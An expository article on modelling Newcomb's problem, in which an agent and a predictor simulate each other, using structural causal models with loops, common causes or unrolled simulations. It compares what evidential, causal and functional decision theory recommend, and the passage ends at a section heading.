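# Modelling an agent and a predictor that simulate each other: feedback loop, common cause or unrolled simulation

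## What is the problem, and what does a causal model of it have to say?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast this choice, and it put the million in the closed box only if it predicted one-boxing. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

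People who meet the problem tend to find the answer obvious, but they disagree about which answer is right. Martin Gardner described it in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, and the next year his *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's comments on readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing. Another 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that no such predictor can exist because its existence would lead to a contradiction. Benford (2010), who had worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb himself would have taken only the closed box.

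Most of the debate since then has been about which act is rational. A further difficulty is that the forecast depends on how the agent decides, and the agent takes the predictor into account when deciding. In some versions, each simulates the other. Working out what the agent should expect from either act requires a causal model of this mutual dependence. There is more than one way to build that model, and the recommended act can depend on which one is used.

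### Two arguments and their arithmetic

Let A be the agent's act, with A = 1 for one-boxing and A = 0 for two-boxing, and let P be the prediction, coded the same way. The closed box is full exactly when P = 1. The agent's payoff in dollars is U = 1,000,000 × P + 1,000 × (1 − A).

| | Closed box full (P = 1) | Closed box empty (P = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (A = 1) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing (A = 0) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

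The argument for one-boxing weighs each outcome by its probability given the act. Among agents who one-box, 99% find the box full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Among agents who two-box, 99% leave with $1,000 and 1% with $1,001,000, an average of $990 + $10,010 = $11,000. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out that one-boxing comes out ahead on this reckoning as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes the same point about imperfect predictors, using the example of programmers who know an artificial agent's inner workings and can foresee its choice 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, 90% accuracy would still give an average of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

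The calculation needs slightly more than high overall accuracy. Suppose that 99 people in 100 one-box and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, yet every two-boxer finds the box full. The predictor must therefore be right 99% of the time for one-boxers and for two-boxers separately. To include this condition, the model has a fourth quantity, N, for the predictor's error. N equals 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, whatever sort of agent the predictor faces.

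The argument for two-boxing does not depend on probabilities. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now will change that. If the box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better either way, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing.

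Nozick also drew up a second table for the same problem, with columns for "the predictor is right" (N = 0) and "the predictor is wrong" (N = 1). When N = 0, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. When N = 1, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing $1,001,000. Neither act dominates in this table. The two camps can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining the agent acting differently. Two-boxing wins by $1,000 if P is fixed, but one-boxing wins by $999,000 if N is fixed at 0, because the prediction then changes with the act.

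Many of the letter writers settled this by using dominance only if the act makes no difference to the probabilities of the states. Nozick had considered that rule and dropped it because of cases like this one. A man knows that one of two men is his father, and that one of the two carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines its bearers to scholarship. He would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but choosing it would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought it absurd for him to choose baseball to make an early death less likely, since the choice cannot change who his father was. On Nozick's view, a correlation between act and state is a reason to give up dominance only if the act influences the state.

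One-boxers reply that a predictor is unlike a gene. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that the predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about what it will do, which no gene or lesion does. If the agent were disposed to choose differently, the forecast would have been different too. Two-boxers can accept this and still say, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports, that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor fills the box according to what agents do, however they decide, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

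### Equations, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model gives "stays put" a precise meaning. It is a set of equations, one per variable, for how each variable depends on its direct causes and on chance. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds such models for decision problems and writes := instead of = because causation runs only from the right-hand side to the left.

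A small model of Newcomb's problem needs one more variable, F, for the agent's policy. The policy is the rule that determines which act the agent takes given what it knows, including anything it knows about the prediction. In the standard problem the agent knows nothing about what was predicted, so its policy is just a single act, 1 or 0. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents have policy 1 and half have policy 0.

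```
F := 1 or 0, each with probability 0.5
A := F
P := |F − N|
U := 1,000,000 × P + 1,000 × (1 − A)
```

The third line makes the prediction match the policy when N = 0 and differ from it when N = 1. The model's graph has an arrow to each variable from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation, so the arrows run from F to A, from F to P, and from A and P to U. No path along the arrows returns to its starting point, so the graph is acyclic. In an acyclic model, one can draw the chance terms and then compute the variables in order, which always gives exactly one solution, meaning one assignment of values that satisfies all the equations. A model whose arrows form a loop may have no solution or more than one.

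We can evaluate one-boxing in such a model by conditioning or by intervening. Conditioning means looking only at the cases where A = 1. These are the agents with F = 1, and 99% of them find a full box. Intervening, written do(A = 1) in Judea Pearl's notation, means replacing the equation for A with the constant 1 and leaving every other equation alone. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as cutting the action off from its causal ancestors. The act then carries no information about F. Half of the agents still have the policy F = 1, so the box is full in half of all cases, and the expected payoff is $500,000 for do(A = 1) against $501,000 for do(A = 0). With the same equations and predictor, conditioning favours one-boxing by $979,000 and intervening on the act favours two-boxing by $1,000.

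### Three decision theories

Evidential decision theory rates an act by the expected payoff conditional on that act:

E[U | A = a].

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory gives an expected $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so it recommends one-boxing. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the larger figure, but their own 0.99 gives $990,000.) The theory needs only records of what similar agents did and what they received. It runs into trouble when an agent is already sure what it will do. If the agent gives two-boxing probability zero, the expectation conditional on two-boxing is undefined, so the two options can't be compared.

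Causal decision theory rates an act by intervening on it:

E[U | do(A = a)].

If q is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × q + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever q is. The theory is older than its graphical form. In David Lewis's 1981 version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the agent lists the hypotheses about how things do and do not depend causally on its present acts, and weights the payoffs by the probability of each hypothesis. For Newcomb's problem this gives the same sum. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an experiment that would measure the value of each act, in which agents facing the boxes are assigned acts at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. If the predictor could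 anticipate the assignments, the experiment would measure something else.

Functional decision theory supposes a different output of the agent's decision procedure wherever anyone runs that procedure, and rates the result. MacDermott and colleagues write this as an intervention on the policy:

E[U | do(F = f)].

In the small model above, do(F = 1) changes both A and P and gives $990,000, while do(F = 0) gives $11,000, so the theory recommends one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither causes the other's answer, but it makes no sense to imagine the same sum coming out differently on only one of them. The difficulty is that F now stands for something like a mathematical fact, the output of a function, and no one has a general method for finding out what else would change if such a fact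 were different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues go further and say that functional agents cannot yet learn what they need to know, even in principle.

All three theories take the model as given. If we replace the third equation with P := |A − N|, so that the prediction depends on the act itself, then do(A = 1) yields $990,000, and causal decision theory recommends one-boxing too, with no change to its formula. Whether the graph should include this arrow from A to P depends on what the agent and the predictor know about each other in the case being modelled.

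### Three settings that people run together

In the setting Nozick described, the predictor has a model of the agent, and the agent knows only that the predictor is reliable. Sjölander draws no arrow between act and prediction. The act comes after the prediction and so cannot cause it, and the prediction cannot influence an agent who is unaware of it. The correlation comes from whatever the predictor measured, which in his model includes the agent's decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from act to prediction in one of their graphs, but they label it a statistical association and add that an arrow the other way would be no more causal.

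If the agent sees the prediction before choosing, as in the transparent Newcomb problem, where both boxes are open to view, there is a causal arrow from P to A. A policy then specifies a response to each thing the agent might see, rather than a single act. The agent can also try to do the opposite of what it sees predicted. The four correspondents who thought the predictor's existence contradictory therefore had a point, but it doesn't apply to the version they were answering, because an agent who cannot find out the prediction cannot deliberately defy it.

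The setting that gives the most trouble is one in which each side runs, or reasons about, a model of the other. The predictor simulates the agent to see what it will do. The agent simulates the predictor, or thinks through how it works, to see what it will have forecast. Drawn in words, the dependence looks like this:

- act A → the predictor's model of the agent → prediction P
- prediction P → the agent's model of the predictor → act A

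Each line ends where the other begins. Join them and the arrows run both ways between A and P.

Two-sided cases can arise without exotic predictors. In Lewis (1979), *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, each of two prisoners may take a transparent box with $1,000 in it, and each receives a million in an opaque box if the other declines to take his thousand. Each faces Newcomb's payoffs, with the other's choice in place of the prediction, and nothing in the story marks one as the agent and the other as the predictor. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a related case, in which two agents with identical source code play against each other. They remark in a footnote that one could imagine mutual causation between the two policies, but they set the idea aside and model the world from the standpoint of one agent.

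A causal diagram that shows the agent's act and the predictor's forecast causing each other may be misleading. If the predictor made its forecast yesterday, the forecast was caused by the output of yesterday's simulation, which resembles today's act if the simulation was good. Today's act had no influence on it. Similarly, the agent can't see the forecast in the closed box, so it responds to the output of its own model of the predictor. Both arrows therefore leave out a simulation. A modeller can treat each simulated output as the real act or forecast, look for a common cause that makes the two agree, or include the simulation as a separate event with its own causes.

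### Three encodings and two tests

These options lead to three kinds of model. A feedback-loop model keeps both arrows in the drawing, so A is an input to P, P is an input to A, and the two equations have to hold together. A common-cause model has neither arrow. It explains the match between act and prediction by something earlier or more basic that influences both, such as the policy F in the small model above. An unrolled model keeps arrows between agent and predictor but gives every level of simulation, or every round of play, its own copy of A and P, so the arrows never form a loop. The predictor's simulated agent consults a simulated predictor, which consults a further simulated agent, and so on. The chain has to stop somewhere, though, and what happens at the bottom may affect the top.

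Each kind of model gives a useful recommendation only if its equations have exactly one solution for every policy the agent might have and every value of the error N. Suppose the predictor never errs, so that P := A. If the agent does whatever the predictor forecasts, A := P, then one-boxing and two-boxing are both solutions. If the agent does the opposite, A := 1 − P, neither is. The equations must also have exactly one solution after an intervention alters them, because causal and functional decision theory take their numbers from the altered equations.

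The other test is what each of the three theories recommends when applied to the model, with the standing payoffs and the 1% error rate. This test cannot be used alone, because a policy with no solution has no expected payoff to compare with $990,000 or $11,000. If a policy has two solutions, its payoff depends on which one occurs, and someone has to add a rule for choosing between them, because the equations do not contain one.

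## What does the model recommend if choice and prediction form a loop?

The most direct way to record that act and forecast depend on each other is to keep both arrows and write an equation for each:

```
A := F(P)
P := |A − N|
U := 1,000,000 × P + 1,000 × (1 − A)
```

The policy F is now a function that returns an act for each value of P. Since A and P can only be 0 or 1, there are four such functions. An agent can one-box whatever the forecast is, or two-box whatever it is. A copying agent does what the predictor forecast (A := P), and a contrary agent does the opposite (A := 1 − P).

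Loops like this are accepted in other fields. For example, a product's price and the quantity for sale depend on each other. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) cite this example in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* and note that the underlying process has no loop when one follows it through time. The loop can appear when a modeller describes only the state the process settles into. Reading Newcomb's problem this way requires many rounds of play. The article also gives exact conditions under which a model with a loop makes sense.

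### What counts as a solution

Bongers and colleagues divide the variables into endogenous ones (here A, P and U), which have equations, and exogenous ones (here N), which come from outside the model with a fixed probability distribution. A solution is a set of random variables for both groups such that the exogenous ones have exactly the distribution the model states and all the equations hold with probability 1.

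Their simplest examples have two real-valued variables. If x₁ := x₂ and x₂ := x₁, the variables can take any value as long as they are equal, and that shared value can be fixed or follow any probability distribution. If the first equation is x₁ := x₂ + 1 instead, there is no solution.

One of their theorems matters a great deal for a predictor that sometimes errs. A model has a solution if and only if its equations have one for almost every value of the exogenous variables, meaning that the exceptions have total probability zero. A model whose equations clash in 1% of cases therefore has no solution, even though its equations can be solved in the other 99%.

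A model is uniquely solvable if, for almost every value of the exogenous variables, exactly one assignment of the endogenous variables satisfies the equations. All its solutions then have the same distribution, so the expected payoff is a single number. Bongers and colleagues also apply the condition to subsets of the endogenous variables. The equations for a subset must have exactly one solution whatever values the other endogenous variables take. They call a model simple if every subset meets this condition. All acyclic models are simple, and a simple model remains simple after any intervention.

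A loop can be simple, so a loop on its own does not make a model defective. For example, let price := 12 − quantity and quantity := 2 × price. Only a price of 4 and a quantity of 8 satisfy both equations. If a government fixes the price at 5, the quantity becomes 10, and if it fixes the quantity at 6, the price becomes 6.

In Newcomb's loop, A passes the test on its own because F(P) is one definite act for any given P. P also passes on its own, and A and P always determine U. Whether the model is simple therefore depends on whether A and P pass together.

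### The four policies

Bongers and colleagues do not discuss Newcomb's problem. The solution counts and payoffs that follow are new calculations, which apply their definitions to it.

With a perfect predictor, N is always 0 and P := A. An agent that always one-boxes then has one solution, A = 1 and P = 1, and an agent that always two-boxes has one, A = 0 and P = 0. The contrary agent has none. The copying agent has two, one paying $1,000,000 and the other $1,000, and the equations don't determine which occurs. Any random mixture of the two is also a solution, so the copying agent's expected payoff could be any amount from $1,000 to $1,000,000.

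With the 1% error rate, each policy needs checking twice, once for N = 0 and once for N = 1.

| Policy | N = 0 (probability 0.99) | N = 1 (probability 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One solution: A = 1, P = 1, pays $1,000,000 | One solution: A = 1, P = 0, pays $0 |
| Always two-box | One solution: A = 0, P = 0, pays $1,000 | One solution: A = 0, P = 1, pays $1,001,000 |
| Copying agent | Two solutions: A = P = 1 or A = P = 0 | None |
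| Contrary agent | None | Two solutions: A = 1, P = 0 or A = 0, P = 1 |

A copying agent makes its act equal to the forecast, so its model has no solution when the predictor errs. The contrary agent's act always differs from the forecast, so its model has a solution only when the predictor errs. By the theorem above, neither model has any solution if the predictor has a 1% chance of erring. For the copying agent, this is worse than the case with a perfect predictor, where its model had too many solutions.

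The problem remains when such agents are mixed into a larger population. If F is exogenous, one agent in 1,000 copies the forecast and the others ignore it, then a copying agent coincides with an error with probability 0.00001. Because this probability is above zero, the model of the whole population has no solution.

We can't simply discard the impossible cases, because the definition of a solution requires N to keep its stated distribution. If we did discard them, copying agents would only ever meet N = 0, so the predictor would always be right about them, while contrary agents would only ever meet N = 1, so it would always be wrong about them. The policy would in effect decide whether the predictor errs, although no arrow runs from F to N. This would also contradict Newcomb's story, in which the predictor is supposed to be 99% reliable whatever sort of agent it faces.

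When a loop is not uniquely solvable, one variable can influence another even though no path of arrows leads from one to the other. Bongers and colleagues give an example with four variables. The equation for the third is x₃ := x₃, which any number satisfies, and the fourth copies the third. The equation for the second has a solution only when the first and third are equal. Setting the first variable by intervention therefore changes the fourth.

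The lack of a unique solution does not come from the way N enters the equation either. A predictor could instead read the agent perfectly with probability 0.98 and otherwise toss a fair coin, and it would still be right 99% of the time about agents who ignore the forecast. When the coin decides, the copying agent and the contrary agent each have one solution. In the other 98% of cases, the copying agent still has two and the contrary agent has none, so neither agent's model is uniquely solvable.

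MacDermott and colleagues meet the same obstacle in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent actually sees the forecast. They find that a loop is unavoidable if the predictor forecasts the act itself, and that an agent that one-boxes exactly when the million is missing makes every forecast wrong. They add that the problem isn't fundamentally causal, because the purely statistical claim that 99% of one-boxers find the box full and 99% of two-boxers find it empty is also false of such an agent. They fix the problem by changing what the predictor forecasts.

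### The loop works only when it isn't a loop

The table shows this pattern because a function from {0, 1} to {0, 1} must be constant, return its input unchanged or swap it. The predictor's equation returns A unchanged when N = 0 and swaps it when N = 1. If the policy also returns its input P unchanged or swaps it, a value of A that goes once round the loop, through P and back to A, comes back either unchanged or swapped. If it comes back unchanged, both values are solutions, and if it comes back swapped, neither is. For there to be exactly one solution, both starting values must lead to the same act, so either the predictor's equation or the policy must be constant. An accurate predictor's forecast depends on the act, so the policy must not depend on the forecast.

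Bongers and colleagues draw an arrow into a variable only from the variables that its equation needs. If F returns 1 for either forecast, the equation A := F(P) is equivalent to A := 1, so by their definition P is not a parent of A, and the only arrow left runs from A to P. The loop model of Newcomb's problem is therefore uniquely solvable only for agents whose choice does not depend on the forecast, and for those agents the graph has no loop.

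This depends on there being only two possible acts. Suppose the agent can also walk away with nothing, and that it one-boxes if the predictor forecasts walking away and two-boxes otherwise. With a perfect predictor, the only forecast that comes true is two-boxing, so the loop has exactly one solution even though the agent uses the forecast. In the market example, price and quantity can settle at intermediate values. An agent that chooses a probability of one-boxing, rather than an act, can also settle at an intermediate value, and letting the contrary agent choose this way is one of the repairs people propose.

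### Intervening on the loop

An intervention on the act strikes out A := F(P) and puts a constant in its place. Under do(A = 1), two equations remain for the act and the forecast:

```
A := 1
P := |1 − N|
```

After the intervention, the equations have exactly one solution for each value of N, whatever the policy was. This reduces two solutions to one for a copying agent facing a perfect predictor, and creates a solution for the contrary agent, which had none. Intervening on P has a similar effect, since P becomes constant and A := F(P) then has one value. Either intervention breaks the loop and leaves a chain that can be computed in order.

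Interventions that leave a loop in place can also remove a model's solutions. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three equations. Without noise terms, they are x₁ := x₂, x₂ := x₁ + x₃ and x₃ := −x₁, and the only solution has all three variables at zero. If x₃ is set to 1, the other two equations require x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁ + 1, which is impossible. This happens because x₃ had been cancelling out part of the loop between x₁ and x₂, and it can't do that when it is held fixed. Setting x₂ to 1 as well restores a solution, with all three variables at 1.

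The same thing can happen in Newcomb's game. Add a switch S, which is 1 if the agent consults the forecast and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that S is normally 0, and that the agent one-boxes when S = 0 and does the opposite of the forecast when S = 1. The model then has exactly one solution for each value of N. Under do(S = 1) it has none, because the agent then contradicts every forecast. An experimenter could therefore make the model insoluble by getting the agent to look at the forecast, without intervening on the act or the predictor.

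Causal decision theory needs only interventions on the act, and those are always solvable here. The payoffs are:

```
E[U | do(A = 1)] = 0.99 × 1,000,000         = 990,000
E[U | do(A = 0)] = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 =  11,000
```

The theory recommends one-boxing by a margin of $979,000. The figures are the same for all four policies because the intervention deletes the policy. They are defined even for a contrary agent, for whom the model has no solution until an intervention overrides the act. An agent that follows the recommendation always one-boxes, and for that policy the loop has one solution, with an expected payoff of exactly $990,000.

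Evidential and functional decision theory agree where they can be applied. Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, which requires a probability distribution. If every agent in the population ignores the forecast, that distribution exists and conditioning gives the same two figures. If even one agent in a thousand copies the forecast, there is no distribution and evidential decision theory cannot be applied, though intervening on the act still works. Functional decision theory gives the same figures for always one-boxing and always two-boxing, but no figure for the copying and contrary policies.

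The causal calculation rates the acts as if the agent had not yet learned the forecast, but the arrow from P to A is supposed to mean that the forecast reaches the agent. In the version of causal decision theory that MacDermott and colleagues give, the agent intervenes on the act and also conditions on whatever it has observed. Once it has observed P, the arrow from A to P makes no difference, because the payoff depends only on A and P. Causal decision theory then recommends two-boxing, which is $1,000 better for either forecast. That policy also ignores the forecast, so the loop has one solution, and the agent earns $11,000 on average. The case for one-boxing therefore requires an agent that does not know the forecast, and for such an agent there is no reason to draw the arrow from P to A.

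### The arrow that two-boxers reject

The $990,000 comes entirely from the arrow from A to P. Deleting the arrow from P to A leaves the numbers unchanged, but deleting the arrow from A to P makes two-boxing better by $1,000. A two-boxer can accept every step of the calculation and object only to the equation P := |A − N|. The equation correctly describes how often act and forecast match, but as a causal equation it also implies that if someone overrode the agent's choice at the last moment, the contents of a box filled the day before would change to match the new choice.

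The two sides expect very different results from the randomised experiment that MacDermott and colleagues describe. Suppose there are 1,000 players, half disposed to one-box and half to two-box. The predictor fills the boxes in the morning, and at noon a lottery assigns 500 players to each act. The loop's equations imply that about 495 of the 500 players assigned to one-box will find the million, compared with about 5 of those assigned to two-box. A two-boxer expects about 250 in each group, because the predictor worked from the players' dispositions and the lottery is independent of them.

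If agents ignore the forecast, records of ordinary play could not show whether the forecast depends on the act, as in the loop, or on the policy. For these agents, the two models are what Bongers and colleagues call observationally equivalent, meaning that their solutions have the same distributions. Both give a 99% match between forecast and act for one-boxers and for two-boxers. The models differ only when something overrides the act, so they are not interventionally equivalent, which would require the distributions to stay the same after every intervention.

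Some philosophers have defended the arrow. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), Schmidt argued in 1998 that a Newcomb problem with a highly accurate predictor is best seen as involving backward causation, although his own scenario has none in the ordinary sense. McKay, writing in 2004 about a perfect predictor, allowed that a player might come to believe that acts can influence an apparently past prediction. She then decided that backward causation "brings in a whole host of new problems" and considered instead whether somebody might be cheating. Cheating would justify the arrow without backward causation. If an accomplice can empty the box after seeing the choice, the act affects the box's contents, and causal decision theory is right to recommend one-boxing. But this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the contents were not settled in advance.

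An agent can have an ordinary causal influence on the prediction if that influence starts early enough. *When to take one box, when to take two* points out that an agent who deliberates before the predictor acts may affect the prediction, so the standard problem must leave ample time for thought after the boxes are fixed. Sjölander draws a similar distinction for interventions. If the agent's decision theory influences the prediction, the predictor can adapt when someone changes that theory from outside. If it doesn't, the predictions may stop being accurate. In both accounts, the influence begins with how the agent reasons before the predictor commits, so a causal arrow drawn from the act starts too late.

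## What if the agent can act so that the prediction is false?

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in an early article on causal decision theory, the agent can see what is in the second box and so knows the prediction. A contrary agent can then take both boxes when it sees the million and only the second box when it sees that box is empty. No predictor, however skilled, can be 99% reliable against such an agent.

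An agent that sees a full box gets $1,000 more by two-boxing, so greed alone is enough to make it falsify a forecast of one-boxing. Falsifying a forecast of two-boxing means one-boxing in front of an empty box and giving up $1,000, which the agent will do only if proving the predictor wrong is worth more than that to it.

### Predicting the policy instead of the act

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a repair that they take over from Gary Drescher and from Yudkowsky and Soares. Their predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. That response is F(1), and the model becomes:

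```
P := |F(1) − N|
A := F(P)
U := 1,000,000 × P + 1,000 × (1 − A)
```

P now depends on the policy and the error N, A depends on the policy and P, and only the payoff U depends on A. Computing P, then A, then U gives a single value at each step for any policy and either value of N. MacDermott and colleagues generalise this into a rule for setting up such problems: an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule (their term for the policy) and never on the decision. The graph then has no cycle, and any assumption about how the prediction varies with the rule is compatible with any assumption about how the act varies with the prediction.

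| Policy | No error (probability 0.99) | Error (probability 0.01) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying agent | Full box, one-boxes: $1,000,000 | Empty box, two-boxes: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always one-box | Full box: $1,000,000 | Empty box: $0 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | Empty box: $1,000 | Full box: $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Contrary agent | Empty box, one-boxes: $0 | Full box, two-boxes: $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

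MacDermott and colleagues give the figures for the copying agent and for always two-boxing, and the other two follow from the same equations. (Their footnote for the $11,000 multiplies the 1% by $1,000,000, which would make $10,990. It should use $1,001,000, because the agent takes both boxes.) The copying agent earns $10 more than the agent that always one-boxes because it also takes the $1,000 when the predictor has made a mistake. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which models how well agents with different decision theories do against such a predictor, fills the box by the same rule and makes the same observation about an agent that finds it empty.

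After the repair, "right 99% of the time" now refers to the predictor's accuracy on F(1), the only thing it still forecasts. That accuracy is 99% for both contrary and copying agents. Comparing the contents of the box with the agent's act would instead give an accuracy of 0% for contrary agents and 100% for copying agents.

A predictor could instead forecast F(0), the agent's response to an empty box, and that model is acyclic too. The contrary agent then does best of all. It would one-box if the box were empty, so the predictor fills the box 99% of the time. When the agent sees the million, it takes both boxes, and it averages $990,990. The copying agent's average falls to $10,990. Both models pass the test of having exactly one solution, but they rank the policies differently, so the modeller has to know which response the predictor forecasts.

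Causal decision theory still recommends two-boxing to an agent that sees the forecast. Evidential decision theory agrees here, because the agent can already see into the box, so its act gives it no further evidence about the contents. Functional decision theory recommends the copying policy. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to updatelessness, which means rating policies without first taking into account what the agent has seen. An updateless version of causal decision theory would also recommend one-boxing to an agent that sees a full box.

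MacDermott and colleagues add that causal and evidential agents would bind themselves to one-box on seeing a full box if someone gave them the chance in advance, since it would raise their average to $990,010. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes binding through an extra option that commits the agent from binding through willpower. Willpower can't help an agent that follows causal decision theory, because an agent that plans to leave the $1,000 and then does leave it has stopped following the theory. Meacham also rejects the defence, held by some philosophers, that a decision theory is not at fault for bad results that arise only for agents unable to bind themselves.

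### Forbidding the awkward policies

According to MacDermott and colleagues, Meacham instead deals with the contradiction by stipulating that agents may not follow policies that falsify the prediction. The predictor can then keep forecasting the act.

With a 1% error rate, though, the ban must also cover the copying agent, because its loop model has no solution when the predictor errs. That leaves only the two policies that ignore the box, so the ban removes the policy that earned the most when the predictor forecast F(1).

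The ban also fits awkwardly with Meacham's own definitions. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function from every decision problem an agent might face to an act available in that problem. An agent that sees a full box faces a different decision problem from one that sees an empty box, so a comprehensive strategy can include the contrary policy. The ban is a separate rule about who may play, and it leaves open what would happen if a contrary agent played anyway.

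### Predictors inside the world they predict

Philosophers were arguing about contrary agents before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called a person contrapredictive if they care more about proving a predictor wrong than about choosing the better option. His subject chooses rationally, knows exactly what information the predictor has, and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implies that the subject will choose option m, the subject will work this out and choose something else. The information must therefore imply a false forecast or none.

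This argument works even if nobody reveals anything to the subject. Scriven thought this made it more interesting than the familiar point that an announced prediction can defeat itself, because secrecy avoids that problem but doesn't help a predictor that is unable to make the forecast. Closing the box in Newcomb's problem therefore offers limited protection, since an agent that can reconstruct the forecast doesn't need to look inside.

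Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, accept that the predictor must fail but think Scriven misdescribed why. In their version, the predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time, and the subject reads the slip and later does the opposite. The predictor succeeds only if P = A, which the subject's behaviour rules out, as in the loop model of a contrary agent. Suppose the predictor finds no answer and writes 0 by default, and the subject then chooses 1. An observer outside the universe who knew its laws and initial state could foresee both events, so this information does imply what the subject will do, contrary to Scriven. A predictor inside the universe can't put the right answer on the slip, because what it writes is one of the causes of the act.

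Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between the outside observer and the inside predictor by counting equations. In a deterministic universe, the initial state fixes P with one equation and A with another. The outside observer's forecast is a third quantity, P*, and the equation P* = A gives it a value. The inside predictor has no third quantity, so P = A is an extra constraint on two values that are already fixed, and they may not satisfy it.

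The same distinction explains what goes wrong in the loop model. Its equation P := |A − N| treats a requirement on the predictor's accuracy as the mechanism that produces the forecast. This causes no problem when the agent ignores the forecast. When the agent is contrary, the real mechanism still produces forecasts, but they are wrong. The model's equations have no solution in that case because the predictor can't be as accurate as assumed.

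Rummens and Cuypers also consider Scriven's version, in which the subject works out the forecast without seeing it. To do this, the subject must have obtained information about whatever determines the predictor's output, so the two must share a causal history. The subject shares no such history with an outside observer, and so cannot defy that observer's forecast. Rummens and Cuypers fix the time of the forecast, which lets them set aside David Lewis and Jane Richardson's reply to Scriven about how much time each side has for its calculations.

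A system doesn't need a mind to falsify a prediction about itself. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red and a green light that anybody could build. It takes in a prediction of which light it will flash and then flashes the other. If a deterministic universe also had to contain a system able to predict everything, connecting that system to the box would produce a self-defeating chain of causes, much like a time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather. Time-travel stories can avoid the contradiction if the gun jams or the traveller slips, but then the initial conditions must be arranged so that a mishap always occurs. Discarding the impossible cases from the loop model has a similar effect, because the predictor's errors then have to depend on the agent's policy.

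Ismael first argues that determinism doesn't imply that such a predictor exists. The future follows only from the total state of the world, and a system inside the world can never establish that it has collected all the facts. This does little to settle Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has to foresee only one choice and may be wrong 1% of the time. Ismael's second argument applies to any predictor. To simulate the light box, the predictor needs to know the box's input, but that input is the result of the simulation. Ismael compares this to asking an oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If the oracle is instead asked whether its answer will be "yes", either answer would be correct, but its knowledge doesn't determine which one to give. A predictor facing a copying agent is in the same position.

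The same construction appears in the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop. Given a supposed halting checker, one could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker returns "stops" and stops if it returns "loops". Victor Gijsbers argued in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2021) that this resemblance is relevant to solving the paradox.

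### Three assumptions that cannot all hold

In her 2019 post *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Amanda Askell describes a machine that predicts with 99% accuracy what Bob will do, as long as he doesn't see its predictions. If Bob learns that someone gives him a 50% chance or more of doing something, he doesn't do it, and if the chance is below 50%, he does. Researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do after he has seen its answer. Askell sorts the possible answers by what each one gives up.

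Askell identifies three assumptions behind the puzzle that can't all be true. The first, Prediction, is that some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process. The second, Rebellion, is that some process, when fed a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else. The third, Co-implementation, is that someone can run the rebelling process with the predicting process inside it. People usually take the halting problem to refute its version of Prediction and the grandfather paradox to refute its version of Rebellion. Askell notes that few people deny Co-implementation, because there is rarely any independent reason why the two processes couldn't run together. She is willing to give up Prediction and doesn't find this very worrying, since the failures occur where a prediction affects the outcome being predicted.

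The same sorting works for the versions of Newcomb's problem. Having the predictor forecast F(1) drops Prediction for acts but keeps it for one part of the policy. Banning contrary policies drops Rebellion. Closing the lid drops Co-implementation, but only for agents that can't work out the forecast themselves.

### Gaifman's acyclicity principle

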